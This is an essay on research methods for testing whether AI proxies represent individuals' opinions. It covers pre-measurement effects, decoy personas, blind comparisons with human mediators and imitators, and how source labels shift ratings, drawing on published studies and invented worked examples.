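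A resident who has just answered 40 may feel bound to that number. Because of this risk, Jakesch and colleagues asked about opinions only after their writing task. If the resident finds the statement convincing but answers 40 again, the before-and-after comparison underestimates persuasion.

Asking first can also have the opposite effect. The question may start her thinking about a charge she had never considered, so that she reads the statement more closely and learns more from it. Or she may report a change because she guesses that the researchers hope to see one.

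A study that measures everyone's views beforehand can't separate the effects of being asked from the persuasion it is meant to measure. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their stance on topics such as universal basic income, showed them three Reddit comments on each, and asked again. People often gave the same answer both times, which may be because the comments didn't convince them or because they wanted to be consistent.

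Researchers running political survey experiments usually measured opinions only after people had seen the material, because they feared that asking twice would change the results. *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) compared this design with asking both before and after. According to the preprint, *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias*, asking twice made estimates much more precise across six studies and introduced "little to no bias".

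Asking people's views beforehand makes a study more precise because the analysis can account for where each person started. Suppose residents' answers before and after have a correlation of 0.8. Adjusting for the first answer removes 0.8², or 64 percent, of the variance in the second, so a study of 360 residents would be about as precise as one of 1,000 that asked only afterwards.

Many researchers adopted the method because of that one paper. In *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, Jordan, Trexler and Ollerenshaw pointed out that nobody else had tested it. They carried out a partial replication. The later version, *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, covers six classic political science experiments with 13,163 American adults in total and favours repeated measures for most uses.

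This is good evidence that asking first usually does little harm in survey experiments. It is less certain to apply to proxies, because a news story or a policy argument doesn't claim to be the reader's own opinion. A resident who has just answered 40 can compare that number with her proxy's statement, and she may catch an error she would otherwise have missed.

### Testing the first question itself

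Researchers can measure the effect of asking first with a design that the psychologist Richard Solomon published in 1949. In the layout described in MRC CBU's *Solomon's four group design*, a guide from a research unit in Cambridge, two groups answer before and after, and two answer only afterwards. One group of each pair receives the treatment, which in a proxy study means reading the proxy's statement. Here are invented results for the road charge:

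| Asked beforehand? | Read the statement? | Average afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 55 |
| Yes | No | 42 |
| No | Yes | 57 |
| No | No | 41 |

Reading the statement raised the average by 13 points (55 − 42) among residents who answered beforehand and by 16 points (57 − 41) among the others. Asking first therefore reduced the measured effect by 3 points, perhaps because people wanted to be consistent. The question also had a small effect of its own, since people who read nothing averaged 1 point higher if they had answered it before.

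The design needs a lot of people. If residents' answers have a standard deviation of 25 points and each group has 250 members, the standard error of that 3-point difference is

25 × √(4/250) = 3.2 points,

so it could easily be due to chance. It would take about 4,300 residents for a difference of 3 points to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. A smaller study can still rule out a large distortion, which is probably the more important thing to know.

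Most proxies depend on an interview, so residents who skip the first survey question still tell the interviewer what they think of the charge, and may feel just as bound by that. In the budget experiment, the agent began by asking how to distribute the funding, so participants would have answered nearly the same question even without the earlier survey. In such cases, the four-group design can measure only the effect of also asking for a number. To get a group that has not yet stated a view, researchers would have to build the proxy from material on other subjects.

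Researchers can make the first question less conspicuous by mixing it with questions on other topics, or by asking it weeks earlier, as one of the experiments on writing assistants did. A longer gap gives opinions more time to drift, but researchers can measure that drift by asking the same questions, equally far apart, of a group that isn't exposed to the AI.

Comparing the two groups that read the statement also shows whether recording people's views beforehand affects endorsement. If 70 percent of the residents who gave their view beforehand say the statement represents them, compared with 82 percent of those who didn't, then recording the prior view made people stricter judges. The study's endorsement rate is then lower than the proxy would get in ordinary use, where nobody asks residents to rate their views first.

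## A month of chats and four unlabelled AI personas

If people rate only the text their own proxy wrote, researchers can't tell how highly they would have rated a text about somebody else. In *AI and My Values*, Yun and colleagues therefore mixed a proxy's answers with those of three other AI personas and didn't tell participants which was which.

Twenty people in their twenties texted with a chatbot called Day, which had instructions to behave like a friend but none to find out about their values. On average, participants sent about 159 messages each, and their first and last chats were 24 days apart. They also filled in a 57-item questionnaire that measures 19 values, such as achievement, tradition and care for nature. Finally, they wrote and answered three questions they would ask a possible friend, such as "What makes you laugh?"

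In a later interview, participants read four answers to each of five questions. They had written three of the questions themselves, and the other two were dilemmas given to everyone: what the wealthy owe society, and whether a thriving society depends more on community bonds or on individual freedom. Participants rated each answer from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me").

A language model wrote all the answers. For the chat persona, it used what it had gathered from the participant's conversations with Day. For the survey persona, it used only the participant's 19 value scores. For the opposite persona, it reversed what it had gathered about the participant from the chats. For the random persona, it used randomly generated value scores and no information about the participant. The software shuffled the answers and revealed the labels only after participants had rated every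 answer.

| Persona | Wealth | Community or freedom | Participant's own questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.80 (1.24) | 4.95 (1.00) | 4.83 (1.25) | 77% |
| Survey | 4.85 (1.31) | 4.50 (1.32) | 4.62 (1.22) | 73% |
| Random | 3.55 (1.28) | 3.35 (1.46) | 3.70 (1.42) | 51% |
| Opposite | 2.85 (1.31) | 3.10 (1.59) | 2.27 (1.36) | 35% |

Figures in brackets are standard deviations. On the percentage scale, a rating of 1 is 0 percent and a rating of 6 is 100 percent.

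### The lead over a random persona

On participants' own questions, the chat persona scored 4.83 and the opposite persona 2.27, a gap of 2.56 points. The gap was smaller on the shared dilemmas, at 1.95 points for wealth and 1.85 for community. Yun and colleagues take the large gap on personal questions as evidence that personas built from conversations capture an individual's voice better than generic approaches.

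The ratings don't support that conclusion. The chat persona scored about the same on all three kinds of question, and its lead over the opposite persona grew on the personal ones because the opposite persona did worse there. The random persona is a better example of a generic approach. The chat persona's lead over it was smallest on the personal questions, at 1.13 points, compared with 1.25 on wealth and 1.60 on community.

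The random persona also shows roughly how readily participants accept generic answers. Its answers scored close to 3.5 on average, the middle of the scale, and some participants gave them middling scores because they were "nice" or general enough to suit anyone. The chat persona's 77 percent is therefore better compared with the random persona's 51 percent than with zero. Leads of more than a point are still unlikely to be due to chance, even with 20 people. Politeness and good prose can't easily explain them either, since the same model wrote the random persona's answers and the participants didn't know which persona had given which answer.

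But a random persona is probably easier to reject than a real stranger. Random scores can describe someone who cares intensely about both obeying rules and taking risks, which few real people do. The 20 participants, by contrast, were all young, and many were students, so they may have had a lot in common.

That possibility also makes the survey persona's high ratings hard to interpret. This persona scored almost as well as the chat persona, even though the model had no personal facts or turns of phrase to draw on. The 19 scores may have been enough to work out what each person thought. Or the participants may have had such similar values that they would have liked each other's survey personas just as much. No participant rated another's survey persona, so the study can't show which explanation is right.

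### Fifteen preferred their own chart, and thirteen were convinced

Yun and colleagues also had a language model fill in the 57-item questionnaire for each participant, using only the chats. They showed each participant a chart of the model's scores and a chart of the participant's own scores, without saying where either came from, and asked which represented their values better. Fifteen chose the chart from their own questionnaire and five chose the model's. If all 20 had chosen at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4 percent of the time.

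Participants recognised themselves better here than in Carlson's astrology test, where people couldn't pick out their own personality profiles. The charts may have been easier to understand because participants could bring up a definition of each value, and they may also have remembered some of their questionnaire answers.

The AI's score was within one point of the participant's in 64 percent of cases, but two numbers picked at random from 1 to 6 would be that close 44 percent of the time. Yun and colleagues also report a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, where 0 is the chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. It averaged about 0.25 across the 19 values. For the freedom to develop one's own ideas, 75 percent of the AI's scores were within a point, but the chance-corrected figure was only 0.01. This can happen when nearly everyone gives similar answers and the model does too.

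At the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI systems can understand human values. Since 15 had preferred their own chart to the AI's, at least eight (15 + 13 − 20) did both. These responses are compatible, because an AI could understand someone fairly well and still do worse than their own answers. But agreeing that AI can understand human values is a judgment about the technology. Forer's students made a similar judgment when they praised a questionnaire from which he had learned nothing about them. Some of the 13 may also have believed this before they met Day.

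### What the AI's reasons may have added

Participants could read the AI's reasons for each of its 57 scores after choosing a chart but before giving that verdict. The AI based these reasons on the chats and wrote them in the first person, as if the participant were speaking.

One man had given a 5 to the importance of a secure and stable country. The AI gave it a 2 because the subject had never come up in his chats, and explained that it was "not really something I think about". After reading this, he agreed that he didn't think about it. He may have learned something about himself, but the AI had inferred indifference from his silence, and its fluent explanation may have talked him out of a view he held.

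Participants didn't accept everything they read. The AI inferred that another man cared little about wealth, partly because he had mentioned a cheap kebab. He laughed and called the connection "super forced". An AI's reasons can therefore help people catch its mistakes as well as persuade them.

Participants chose a chart before they saw these reasons, so the reasons can't have affected that choice. They could have affected the final verdict, and the study had no comparison group that finished without seeing them. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that showing the reasons may have made people more accepting.

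Researchers could measure this by showing the AI's score for every item but its reasons for only half of them, chosen at random. Participants would then answer the items again. If they moved 0.2 points towards the AI on items without reasons and 0.6 points on items with them, the reasons would account for 0.4 points. Researchers could also include equally polished reasons for deliberately wrong scores, to learn whether people were responding to the evidence or just to the fluent writing. If people moved just as far towards those scores, the AI's reasons would be a poor guide to its accuracy.

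The order of the tasks may also have affected the persona ratings. Before reading the four sets of answers, participants spent about 20 minutes exploring a map of topics from their chats, with quotations and the AI's comments. This showed them which details the AI had picked up, so an answer that used the same details would have looked familiar. Researchers can avoid this by collecting the ratings before showing participants anything else the AI has produced.

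### Why an opposite is easy to reject

The opposite persona is a weak decoy because participants generally found it easy to spot. One said its answer was obviously the reverse of their own.

In one example from the paper, the chat persona's answer is that the rich have a duty to help others, perhaps by paying for medical research. The opposite persona's answer, less than half as long, is that what the rich do with their money is their own business. Many people would prefer to be associated with the generous answer, so they could choose it without knowing their own views well. People may also rate an opposite persona lower just because it disagrees with them. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) found that participants trusted an AI model more, and thought it more competent, when it shared their opinion.

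People don't always recognise their own profile, even when the alternative is its opposite. In *Evaluating the capability of large language models to personalize science texts* (2024), 23 pupils aged 11 to 13 each chose between paragraphs four times. GPT-4 used these choices to describe how each pupil liked to learn, and wrote an opposite profile from the reversed choices. Only 14 pupils picked the profile based on their actual choices, compared with the 11 or 12 expected from guessing. Four choices may have been too few for an accurate description, or children of that age may not know how they like to learn.

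What the pupils had read just before choosing a profile may also have influenced their choice. Of the 12 who had read science texts tailored to their true profile, nine picked that profile. Of the other 11, who had read texts tailored to the opposite profile, five picked their true one. With so few pupils, the difference could be chance, but it is what researchers would expect if reading a proxy's text affects what people later recognise as their own.

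Researchers can still include a statement that reverses a person's view to check that people are paying attention. If residents reject a reversed statement about the road charge but endorse their proxy's statement, the proxy has probably identified correctly whether they support or oppose the charge. But a standard paragraph against the charge would pass the same test with every opponent. To find out whether a proxy represents one particular opponent, researchers need to compare its text with one made for another real person.

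### Rating a stranger's proxy

No published study seems to have asked people to rate another participant's proxy as if it might be their own. *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (2026) comes close. For each of a series of scenarios, its 20 participants ranked three responses: one based on a profile that an AI had inferred from their messages, one based on their own questionnaire, and one generic. No response was based on another participant's profile.

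Yun and colleagues could have run the test without more interviews. All 20 chat personas had answered the same two dilemmas, so each participant could also have rated the answers from someone else's persona.

If two residents rate both their own proxy's text and the other's, researchers can separate accuracy from two other influences: how generous each rater is and how appealing each text is. Here are invented ratings from 1 to 6:

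| Rater | Text from Anna's proxy | Text from Ben's proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 6 | 5 |
| Ben | 4 | 4 |

The average rating for a person's own text is 5, which looks good. The average for the other person's text is 4.5. The advantage of reading one's own text is therefore only

(6 + 4)/2 − (5 + 4)/2 = 0.5 points.

Anna rates generously, which raises both averages equally. If one text is better written, that cancels out too. Averaged over many pairs of residents, these differences would show how much the ratings depend on whose view the text describes.

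As in the astrology test, people who are very similar make poor decoys for each other. If Anna is at 40 on the road charge and Ben is at 42, his proxy's text can't serve as a decoy for her position, but it may work as one for her reasons. If he worries about small shops and she is thinking of her brother, who works nights, researchers can ask whether each text gives the right reasons.

Researchers can use people's recorded prior views to choose decoys at known distances from the participant's position, such as 10, 20 and 40 points. The participant may easily reject a decoy 40 points away, while one 10 points away tests whether the proxy has captured how strongly she holds her view.

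### How much the choice of decoy can matter

An experiment on personalised AI shows how much the result can depend on the decoy. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) tested a model that sorts news articles into 15 categories using six earlier articles from the same user. They then replaced that user's history with other people's as decoys. The experiment measured the model's accuracy rather than endorsement, but a proxy study involves the same choice of decoys.

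| History given to the model | Accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% | none |
| Mixture of other users' articles, matched for topic and content | 78.4% | 0.9 |
| A similar user's | 75.8% | 3.6 |
| A random user's | 69.2% | 10.1 |
| No history, in training or testing | 77.1% | 2.3 |

The model seems to depend heavily on whose history it has when judged by the random swap, but hardly at all when judged by the closely matched mixture. A random user's history usually covers different topics, so most of the 10-point drop probably reflects the change of topic. When Romanova and colleagues tested users who had not appeared in training, the user's own history beat a similar user's by only 0.65 points, which could be chance.

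A random user's history made the main model almost 8 points less accurate than the model with no history, while the user's own history made it only 2.3 points more accurate. Most of the 10-point gap between the two therefore came from the misleading history lowering accuracy.

The persona ratings show a similar pattern. On participants' own questions, the opposite persona scored 2.56 points below the chat persona, but more than half of that gap (1.43 points) was between the opposite persona and the random one. An ordinary proxy can look excellent when it is compared with a very bad decoy. Researchers can guard against this by including both a stranger's text and one that the model generates without any personal information.

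Text that merely looks personal can also affect a judgment. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for personalised chatbots, an evaluator with no information about the user preferred an unpersonalised response 62.5 percent of the time. When the evaluator had the user's profile, this fell by 7.7 points to 54.8 percent. A scrambled profile removed 57 percent of the shift, so the match between user and profile evidently mattered, but the other 43 percent, or about 3 points, remained.

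### Names, facts and tone

Even a well-chosen decoy fails if a detail gives it away. In the persona experiment, only the chat persona drew on facts from the conversations. One woman noticed that its answers mentioned national parks and her fear of heights, and said this made them feel personal. If a stranger's text mentions a dog she doesn't have, she can reject it without considering the opinion.

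A familiar tone can also distract people from what a text says. One participant's question for a new friend was about their Myers-Briggs type, a popular way of sorting people into 16 personalities. The chat persona answered with an introverted type. The participant considers herself an extrovert, but she thought it was a fair guess for a chatbot that had only met her online. The paper shows a rating of 6 out of 6 for that answer.

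Removing every personal detail would sometimes remove part of the person's view. If Anna opposes the road charge because her brother drives to night shifts, leaving him out removes her reason. Researchers could instead write "a close relative works nights" and give the decoy a detail of the same kind that might also be true of Anna. They should treat names, street names and job titles in the same way. They could then give readers a short list of facts about Anna, without her opinions, and ask which text is hers. If the readers can tell, the texts still contain giveaways.

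Tone is harder to deal with. Yun and colleagues deliberately let the "like me" ratings combine stance (the position an answer takes) with style, because people in their pilot tests judged both together. They accept that an answer could therefore sound right while misstating someone's values. Participants' comments show that an answer can get stance right and style wrong, or the reverse. Some recognised their beliefs in words they would never use. One man had rated the power to make people do what he wants a 2, and the AI rated it a 5. Its explanation sounded like him but exaggerated how much he wanted control.

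The simplest remedy is to ask both "Is this what you think?" and "Is this how you would say it?" The blind judges in *Less Is Personal* (2026) similarly rated AI outputs separately for faithfulness to the task and consistency with the user's style. But a resident who likes a text's tone may also judge its content more leniently, just as participants in the astrology test favoured every section of the reading they liked best.

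Researchers can get a clearer answer by varying stance and style separately. They would have the model write the resident's view in her own style and in a stranger's, and do the same for a view she doesn't hold. The average ratings might look like this (again, the numbers are invented):

| | Her style | A stranger's style |
|---|---|---|
| Her stance | 4.9 | 4.3 |
| A stranger's stance | 3.6 | 2.8 |

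The right stance raises the rating by 4.6 − 3.2 = 1.4 points, averaged over both styles. The right style raises it by 4.25 − 3.55 = 0.7 points, averaged over both stances. A study that compared only her proxy's text with the stranger's would find a difference of 2.1 points, a third of it due to style.

Varying the style alone is practical. In their imitation experiment, Wellyanto and colleagues gave the model a profile of the person's writing style separately from the person's personality scores and autobiography, so researchers could swap that profile between two residents and leave everything else the same. They would also have to remove or rewrite any old messages the model receives, since these show the person's style too. Independent readers should then check that the new style hasn't changed the stance, because AI rewriting can make a position more extreme.

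### When different people's proxies sound alike

Even a carefully chosen stranger makes a poor decoy if the two proxies produce nearly the same text. Low and colleagues found signs of this on Habermolt, a public site where AI agents submit opinions for their users. They converted each opinion into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the vectors were within each discussion. A score of 1 would mean that the vectors pointed in the same direction.

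| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity | Number of opinions |
|---|---|---|
| From its stored memory of the user | 0.745 | 766 |
| From its stored memory, with the agent running outside the site | 0.747 | 107 |
| After interviewing the user on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In the most extreme case, 36 of the 54 opinions in a discussion began with "Technical safety governance is". Almost all the agents had substantial information about their users, but those with longer profiles wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly more alike. The agents running outside the site presumably used a wider range of models, so the similarity is probably not a quirk of one model.

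Low and colleagues suspect that the model's default view of a topic replaces what the agent has recorded about the user. That is plausible, and it fits a finding in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), an earlier version of the paper by Peng and colleagues. Twins with full personal data answered more like twins with only demographic data than like real people. But some of Habermolt's users may agree with one another, and there were no user-written opinions to compare against. The lower similarity after interviews rests on only 33 opinions, and users who take the time for an interview may have more distinctive views to begin with.

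Users are unlikely to fix the problem themselves. Of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents, only eight had ever revised one.

The discussion with the repeated opening shows what this would do to a decoy test. Two opinions picked at random from the 54 would both begin with those words

(36 ÷ 54) × (35 ÷ 53) = 44 percent

of the time. Suppose a resident has to guess between such pairs but always recognises her own text in the others. She would choose correctly in 56 + 44/2 = 78 percent of cases. In practice she might do better, because texts with the same opening can differ later on, or worse, because texts with different openings can make the same points.

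Researchers should choose decoys by people's recorded views, before the proxies write anything, and keep every pair they choose. Dropping pairs whose proxies give similar answers could make the proxies look better than they are. If Anna is at 20 on the road charge, Ben is at 60, and both proxies call for "a fair charge with sensible exemptions", the proxies have failed to represent a real disagreement. Dropping that pair would remove the failure from the results.

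When residents can't tell two texts apart, other readers can help find out why. In *PosterMate* (2025), AI agents playing different characters gave feedback on poster designs, and evaluators tried to match each piece of feedback to a character's description. They matched 52 percent of the feedback on text correctly, compared with 25 percent expected from guessing. In a proxy study, readers could try to match Anna's and Ben's recorded answers to the two texts. If the readers succeed where Anna and Ben fail, the texts do contain the residents' views, but the residents have trouble recognising them. If the readers fail too, the proxies have probably left out whatever sets Anna and Ben apart.

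## AI text compared blind with text written by people

Suppose Anna endorses her proxy's statement and rejects one made for Ben. The proxy has picked up something about her, but a council official who read her interview might have represented her just as well. To find out, researchers need Anna to judge the proxy's statement against one written by a person, such as one the official writes from the same interview, without knowing who wrote which. The best-known experiments of this kind tested statements written for groups and used AI systems that are now several years old.

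### Opinions first, then a statement for the group

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, trained a language model to write statements that people with different opinions could accept. Small groups in the UK received questions such as "Should we lower the speed limit on roads?" Each member rated their agreement with a one-sentence position and then wrote a short opinion. The model drafted 16 statements from these opinions. A second model, trained on earlier participants' ratings, predicted how much each member would agree with each draft, and the system chose the draft with the highest average predicted agreement. The members then rated the chosen statements from 1 to 7 for both agreement and quality.

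In one comparison, Bakker and colleagues asked people in groups of four to rate three of the model's statements alongside the anonymous opinions of the other three members. Participants' average agreement was higher for the model's statements 78 percent of the time. They agreed more with their favourite model statement than with their favourite opinion 65 percent of the time.

There were three texts on each side, so neither side had more chances to produce a favourite. But the people were giving their own views without having seen anyone else's, and weren't trying to write something the others could accept. The model had read all four opinions, including the rater's. It could easily win this comparison even if a person with the same information and task would have written a better statement.

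### Leaving a member's opinion out

Members might also have agreed with the model's statements because the statements would suit anyone. Bakker and colleagues tested this in groups of five by silently leaving one or two members' opinions out of the model's input for some statements. All five members then rated those statements. Members whose opinions were included agreed with the statements more than members whose opinions were left out, by an average of 0.47 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73). They rated the statements' quality only 0.10 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

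Everyone in a group read the same text, so the quality of the writing can't explain the difference in agreement. The statement must have reflected something of the opinions that went into it. This is good evidence that people's agreement depended partly on whether the model had been given their views.

The average gap of 0.47 points is small for a 7-point scale, probably because group members often shared an opinion. In about half the rounds, everyone in the group was on the same side of the question. If leaving someone out made no difference in those rounds, the average gap in the others would be about 0.94 points.

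A blind comparison doesn't show that a statement got anyone's opinion right. A group member may like a statement because it repeats her point about school crossings, even though it reaches a conclusion she rejects.

Researchers can adapt the test to a proxy by leaving out part of one person's interview. They could generate one statement from Anna's whole interview and another from the interview without the passage about her brother's night shifts, which are her reason for opposing the road charge. If she rates the two equally, her approval doesn't depend on whether the proxy was given that reason.

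### The Habermas Machine and human mediators

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) gave the human writers the same job as the AI. Their system, the Habermas Machine, is a successor to the 2022 model. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people will reach agreement if they deliberate under ideal conditions.

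Participants first spent five minutes writing their opinions in private. In 75 groups of six, the researchers picked one member at random to act as mediator and write a statement for the group. They trained the mediators and promised them a generous bonus for each statement the group preferred. The other members then saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine.

Members preferred the machine's statement to the human-written one 56 percent of the time. This narrow lead would arise if 12 percent of choices reflected a real preference for the machine's statement and the rest were made at random (12 + 88/2 = 56). Members also agreed more strongly with the machine's statements and rated their quality higher.

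The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105. Longer statements tended to get better ratings, but the machine's statements still got higher agreement ratings after the researchers accounted for length. Another 155 people, who had not been in the groups, judged the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. Their ratings of how fairly the two kinds of statement summarised the opinions did not differ significantly. The members may therefore have preferred the machine's statements more for their clarity than for their fairness.

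In the standard procedure, participants knew that an algorithm generated the group statements. The main article includes no information on whether the statements were labeled by source in the comparison with mediators, so it is unclear how well the researchers hid the source. Participants' opinions about AI could therefore have raised or lowered the 56 percent.

The machine could also revise a statement after members criticised it, which the mediators could not. Members preferred the revised version in 64 to 68 percent of choices. They might have liked it just because they had worked on it, so Tessler and colleagues repeated the experiment with 50 new groups. After everyone had written criticisms, members compared statements that took the criticisms into account with statements the machine had written without them. Members still ranked the statements that used their criticisms higher.

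This control would suit any study where people correct their proxies. After Anna corrects a statement, researchers could show her one version that uses her correction and another that only rewords the original. If she likes both equally, her higher rating than for the original probably comes from having been consulted.

### Preferring the group's words to one's own

Tessler and colleagues also measured whether people changed their minds. They scored each group's agreement as the percentage of members on one side minus the percentage on the other. A group of five that splits three to two scores 60 − 40 = 20, and one that splits four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60.

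After discussions through the machine, this score rose by about 8 points on average. One person moving from the minority to the majority adds 40 points, so the rise equals one such switch in every five groups. Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without any mediation, and agreement in their groups did not change, so reading other people's views doesn't seem enough to explain the shift.

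At the end of each round, participants chose the best expression of their current view. In 66.6 percent of cases they picked the final group statement over the opinion they had written themselves. Yet in 60.3 percent of cases they said their view had not changed. At least

66.6 + 60.3 − 100 = 26.9 percent

of the time, then, someone said both that their view was the same as before and that the group's text expressed it better than their own.

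Some of these people may have been right to prefer the AI's text, since a paragraph written in five minutes can leave out a lot. Others may have changed their minds without realising it, or admired the writing. The opinion they wrote at the start was still the best record of their prior view, but they preferred the AI's text two thirds of the time. People may therefore prefer a proxy's text to their own even when the proxy's text describes their prior view less accurately.

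### Why a group statement is not a proxy

A group statement can succeed without stating any one member's view. In a session on compulsory voting reproduced in *Habermas Machine*, an online explainer of the experiment, the winning statement proposed that the government invest in ways to raise turnout without forcing anyone to vote. None of the participants had suggested this. It is a useful compromise for a mediator to offer, but a proxy that did the same for Anna would be inventing an opinion for her.

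The members also answered a different question, namely whether they agreed with a statement. People can agree with a statement that leaves out what matters most to them. Tessler and colleagues note that someone may endorse a group statement as the outcome of a fair process even if it doesn't fully match their view.

Later work examines problems that approval of a group statement can hide. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a follow-up essay on the Habermas Machine, warns that the model may wrongly predict the preferences of people who struggle to express themselves or who write in non-standard English. The group's statement would then favour more articulate members. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews critiques of the system and concludes that endorsement is not enough, and that people must also be able to trace how the system represented their contributions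 and contest the result.

On the Habermolt website, agents submit opinions for their users and rank proposed statements for the whole group. Low and colleagues compared ten methods of producing the group statement and found that no method was best at both representing the agents and being specific enough for a policymaker to use. The judges were language models and the comparison covered only ten discussions, but the result makes sense. A statement such as "a fair charge with sensible exemptions" is easy for everyone to accept because it doesn't specify the exemptions.

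### Friends as judges

In the Personal Imitation Game, Wellyanto and colleagues compared how well an AI and human writers could imitate a particular person. A judge chats by text for up to ten minutes with two players, one meant to be somebody the judge knows and the other trying to pass for that person. The software hides the players' names, and a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, discourages questions about birthdays and shared secrets.

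The person to imitate was the researcher who had given the AI ten years of his messages. The 20 friends and colleagues who took part did not know that one of the players would be an AI.

| Players | Judge's choice | Probability of a split at least this uneven by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| AI and a friend imitating him | AI in 7 of 10 rounds | 34% |
| AI and the man himself | The man in 13 of 20 rounds | 26% |

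Neither result is distinguishable from guessing. The AI may imitate him better than his friends do, and its text may still be less convincing than his own, but these rounds can't establish either. If judges pick the right person 65 percent of the time, researchers would need about 85 rounds to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing that from guessing.

The judges may also have been poor at the task. In an earlier experiment with no AI, 30 people played in groups of three who knew each other well, and they identified the right person in only 17 of 30 rounds, which is also consistent with guessing. If judges can't reliably recognise the real thing, their failure to spot a fake is weak evidence that the fake is good, as in Carlson's test of astrology.

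The design may have helped or hindered the AI in other ways. The man answered two chats at once, while a separate copy of the AI handled each one. His friends had already read the AI's messages in the first round, and half of them had spent that round imitating him.

### What friends can and can't judge

Asking somebody else to judge rules out several explanations for a high rating. If only Anna's friend Clara reads the proxy's statement on the road charge, the statement can't change Anna's mind. It also doesn't matter whether Anna wants to seem more considerate than she is, or whether she remembers what she used to think.

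But Clara may never have heard Anna mention the charge. A fluent statement could then persuade Clara that it expresses Anna's view. Clara's judgment is most useful on subjects she and Anna have discussed. Researchers can check her judgment by testing whether she can tell Anna's recorded answers from a stranger's.

The imitation game also measured how people came across more than what views they held. After the all-human games, Wellyanto and colleagues sorted the clues that players had mentioned into 12 kinds. Most groups relied on four: vocabulary, typing habits such as spelling and emojis, how organised someone seemed, and how outgoing they seemed. They rarely mentioned values or preferences. The topics gave them little reason to, because nearly everyone agrees on questions such as whether to save the elephant.

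The AI's mistakes were often about manner too. Judges complained that it used too many emojis and repeated the same greeting. One noticed that it had let an insult pass when the real man would have pushed back. That mistake has more to do with his character, but it doesn't show whether the AI represented his opinions correctly.

Wellyanto and colleagues cite a related experiment, the Individual Turing Test, in which acquaintances ranked possible replies by how likely a particular person was to have written them. Models trained further on the person's messages were better at everyday chat, while models that looked up relevant old messages were better at opinions and preferences. A test that rewards matching someone's chat style could therefore lead researchers to choose the wrong model for a consultation on their opinions.

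Researchers could test standpoint instead by rewriting Anna's recorded view and her proxy's statement in the same plain style, then asking her friends which one is hers.

### Giving the human writer a fair chance

The three comparisons gave their human writers very different chances of success.

| Experiment | Human text | Same purpose as the AI's? | Same material? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakker and colleagues | Other members' opinions | No | No |
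| Tessler and colleagues | A mediator's group statement | Yes | Yes |
| Wellyanto and colleagues | A friend's imitation | Yes | No, the friend relied on memory |

In a proxy study, the writer should receive exactly what the proxy received, such as a transcript of the interview with Anna. A writer who had also conducted the interview would remember where she hesitated, and so might judge the strength of her view better than someone who had only the transcript. The writer also needs enough time to read the transcript, because with only ten minutes for a two-hour interview, the comparison would mostly measure reading speed.

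Both texts should be about the same length. Researchers can adjust for length afterwards, as Tessler and colleagues did, but this can remove a real advantage. A proxy's statement may be longer because it includes a reason that the human writer missed. A safer method is to give both the same range in advance, such as 100 to 120 words, so that each has to select what matters most to Anna.

Any proxy looks good when compared with a weak writer. *Habermas Machine* describes the human mediators as untrained, while Tessler and colleagues say they trained the mediators but acknowledge that none were professionals. The bonus gave the mediators a reason to try, but a narrow win over them, trained or not, doesn't show that the machine would beat an experienced facilitator.

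Researchers should also use several writers, because the result can depend on which writer they hire. Suppose residents rate their proxies' statements 4.6 out of 6 on average, and statements by three writers average 4.1, 4.5 and 4.9. The proxies would beat the first writer by 0.5 points but lose to the third by 0.3. Across all three writers, their lead would be 0.1 points.

The number of drafts also matters. The Habermas Machine chose its statement from many drafts by predicting which one group members would prefer, while each human mediator submitted only one. According to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, this selection step did the most to produce statements that groups endorsed highly. A system that picks its drafts for approval should score well on approval, but the results of Röttger and colleagues suggest that this can reduce accuracy. If a proxy selects its statement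 by predicted approval, researchers should also test one of its drafts picked at random.

### What labels do to ratings

Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, tested how labels affect ratings of summaries of machine-learning papers. Each paper had its original summary, an AI-edited version of that summary, and one that an AI had generated from the full paper. Most of the 69 participants had doctorates or were working towards one. The researchers told about half of them how each summary was produced, and the others had to guess.

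Participants correctly guessed how a summary had been written in 35 of 98 cases, or 36 percent, when chance would give 33 percent. They attributed the whole summary to an AI in only ten cases, although an AI had written all of it in 33. One participant attributed an AI summary to "a well educated researcher who has a clear understanding of the problem".

Participants also rated how far they trusted the summaries, on a scale from −2 to 2:

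| Summary | Trust with source hidden | Trust with source shown |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Written by people, edited by AI | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Generated by AI | 0.51 | 0.54 |

The AI's own summaries had the highest average trust when the source was hidden and the lowest when it was shown, because the labels raised trust in the other two kinds but barely affected trust in the AI's. The differences within each column are small and could be chance, so the study doesn't establish which summaries are best. But the results suggest that labeling the source could change which kind rates highest.

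Labeling a text as AI-written doesn't always raise trust in it. Akpinar and colleagues cite experiments in which people preferred AI-written answers until they learned the source, and others in which identical texts got much better ratings when labeled "human". The effect varies too much for researchers to correct for it with a fixed adjustment, so they need to hide the source in their own study.

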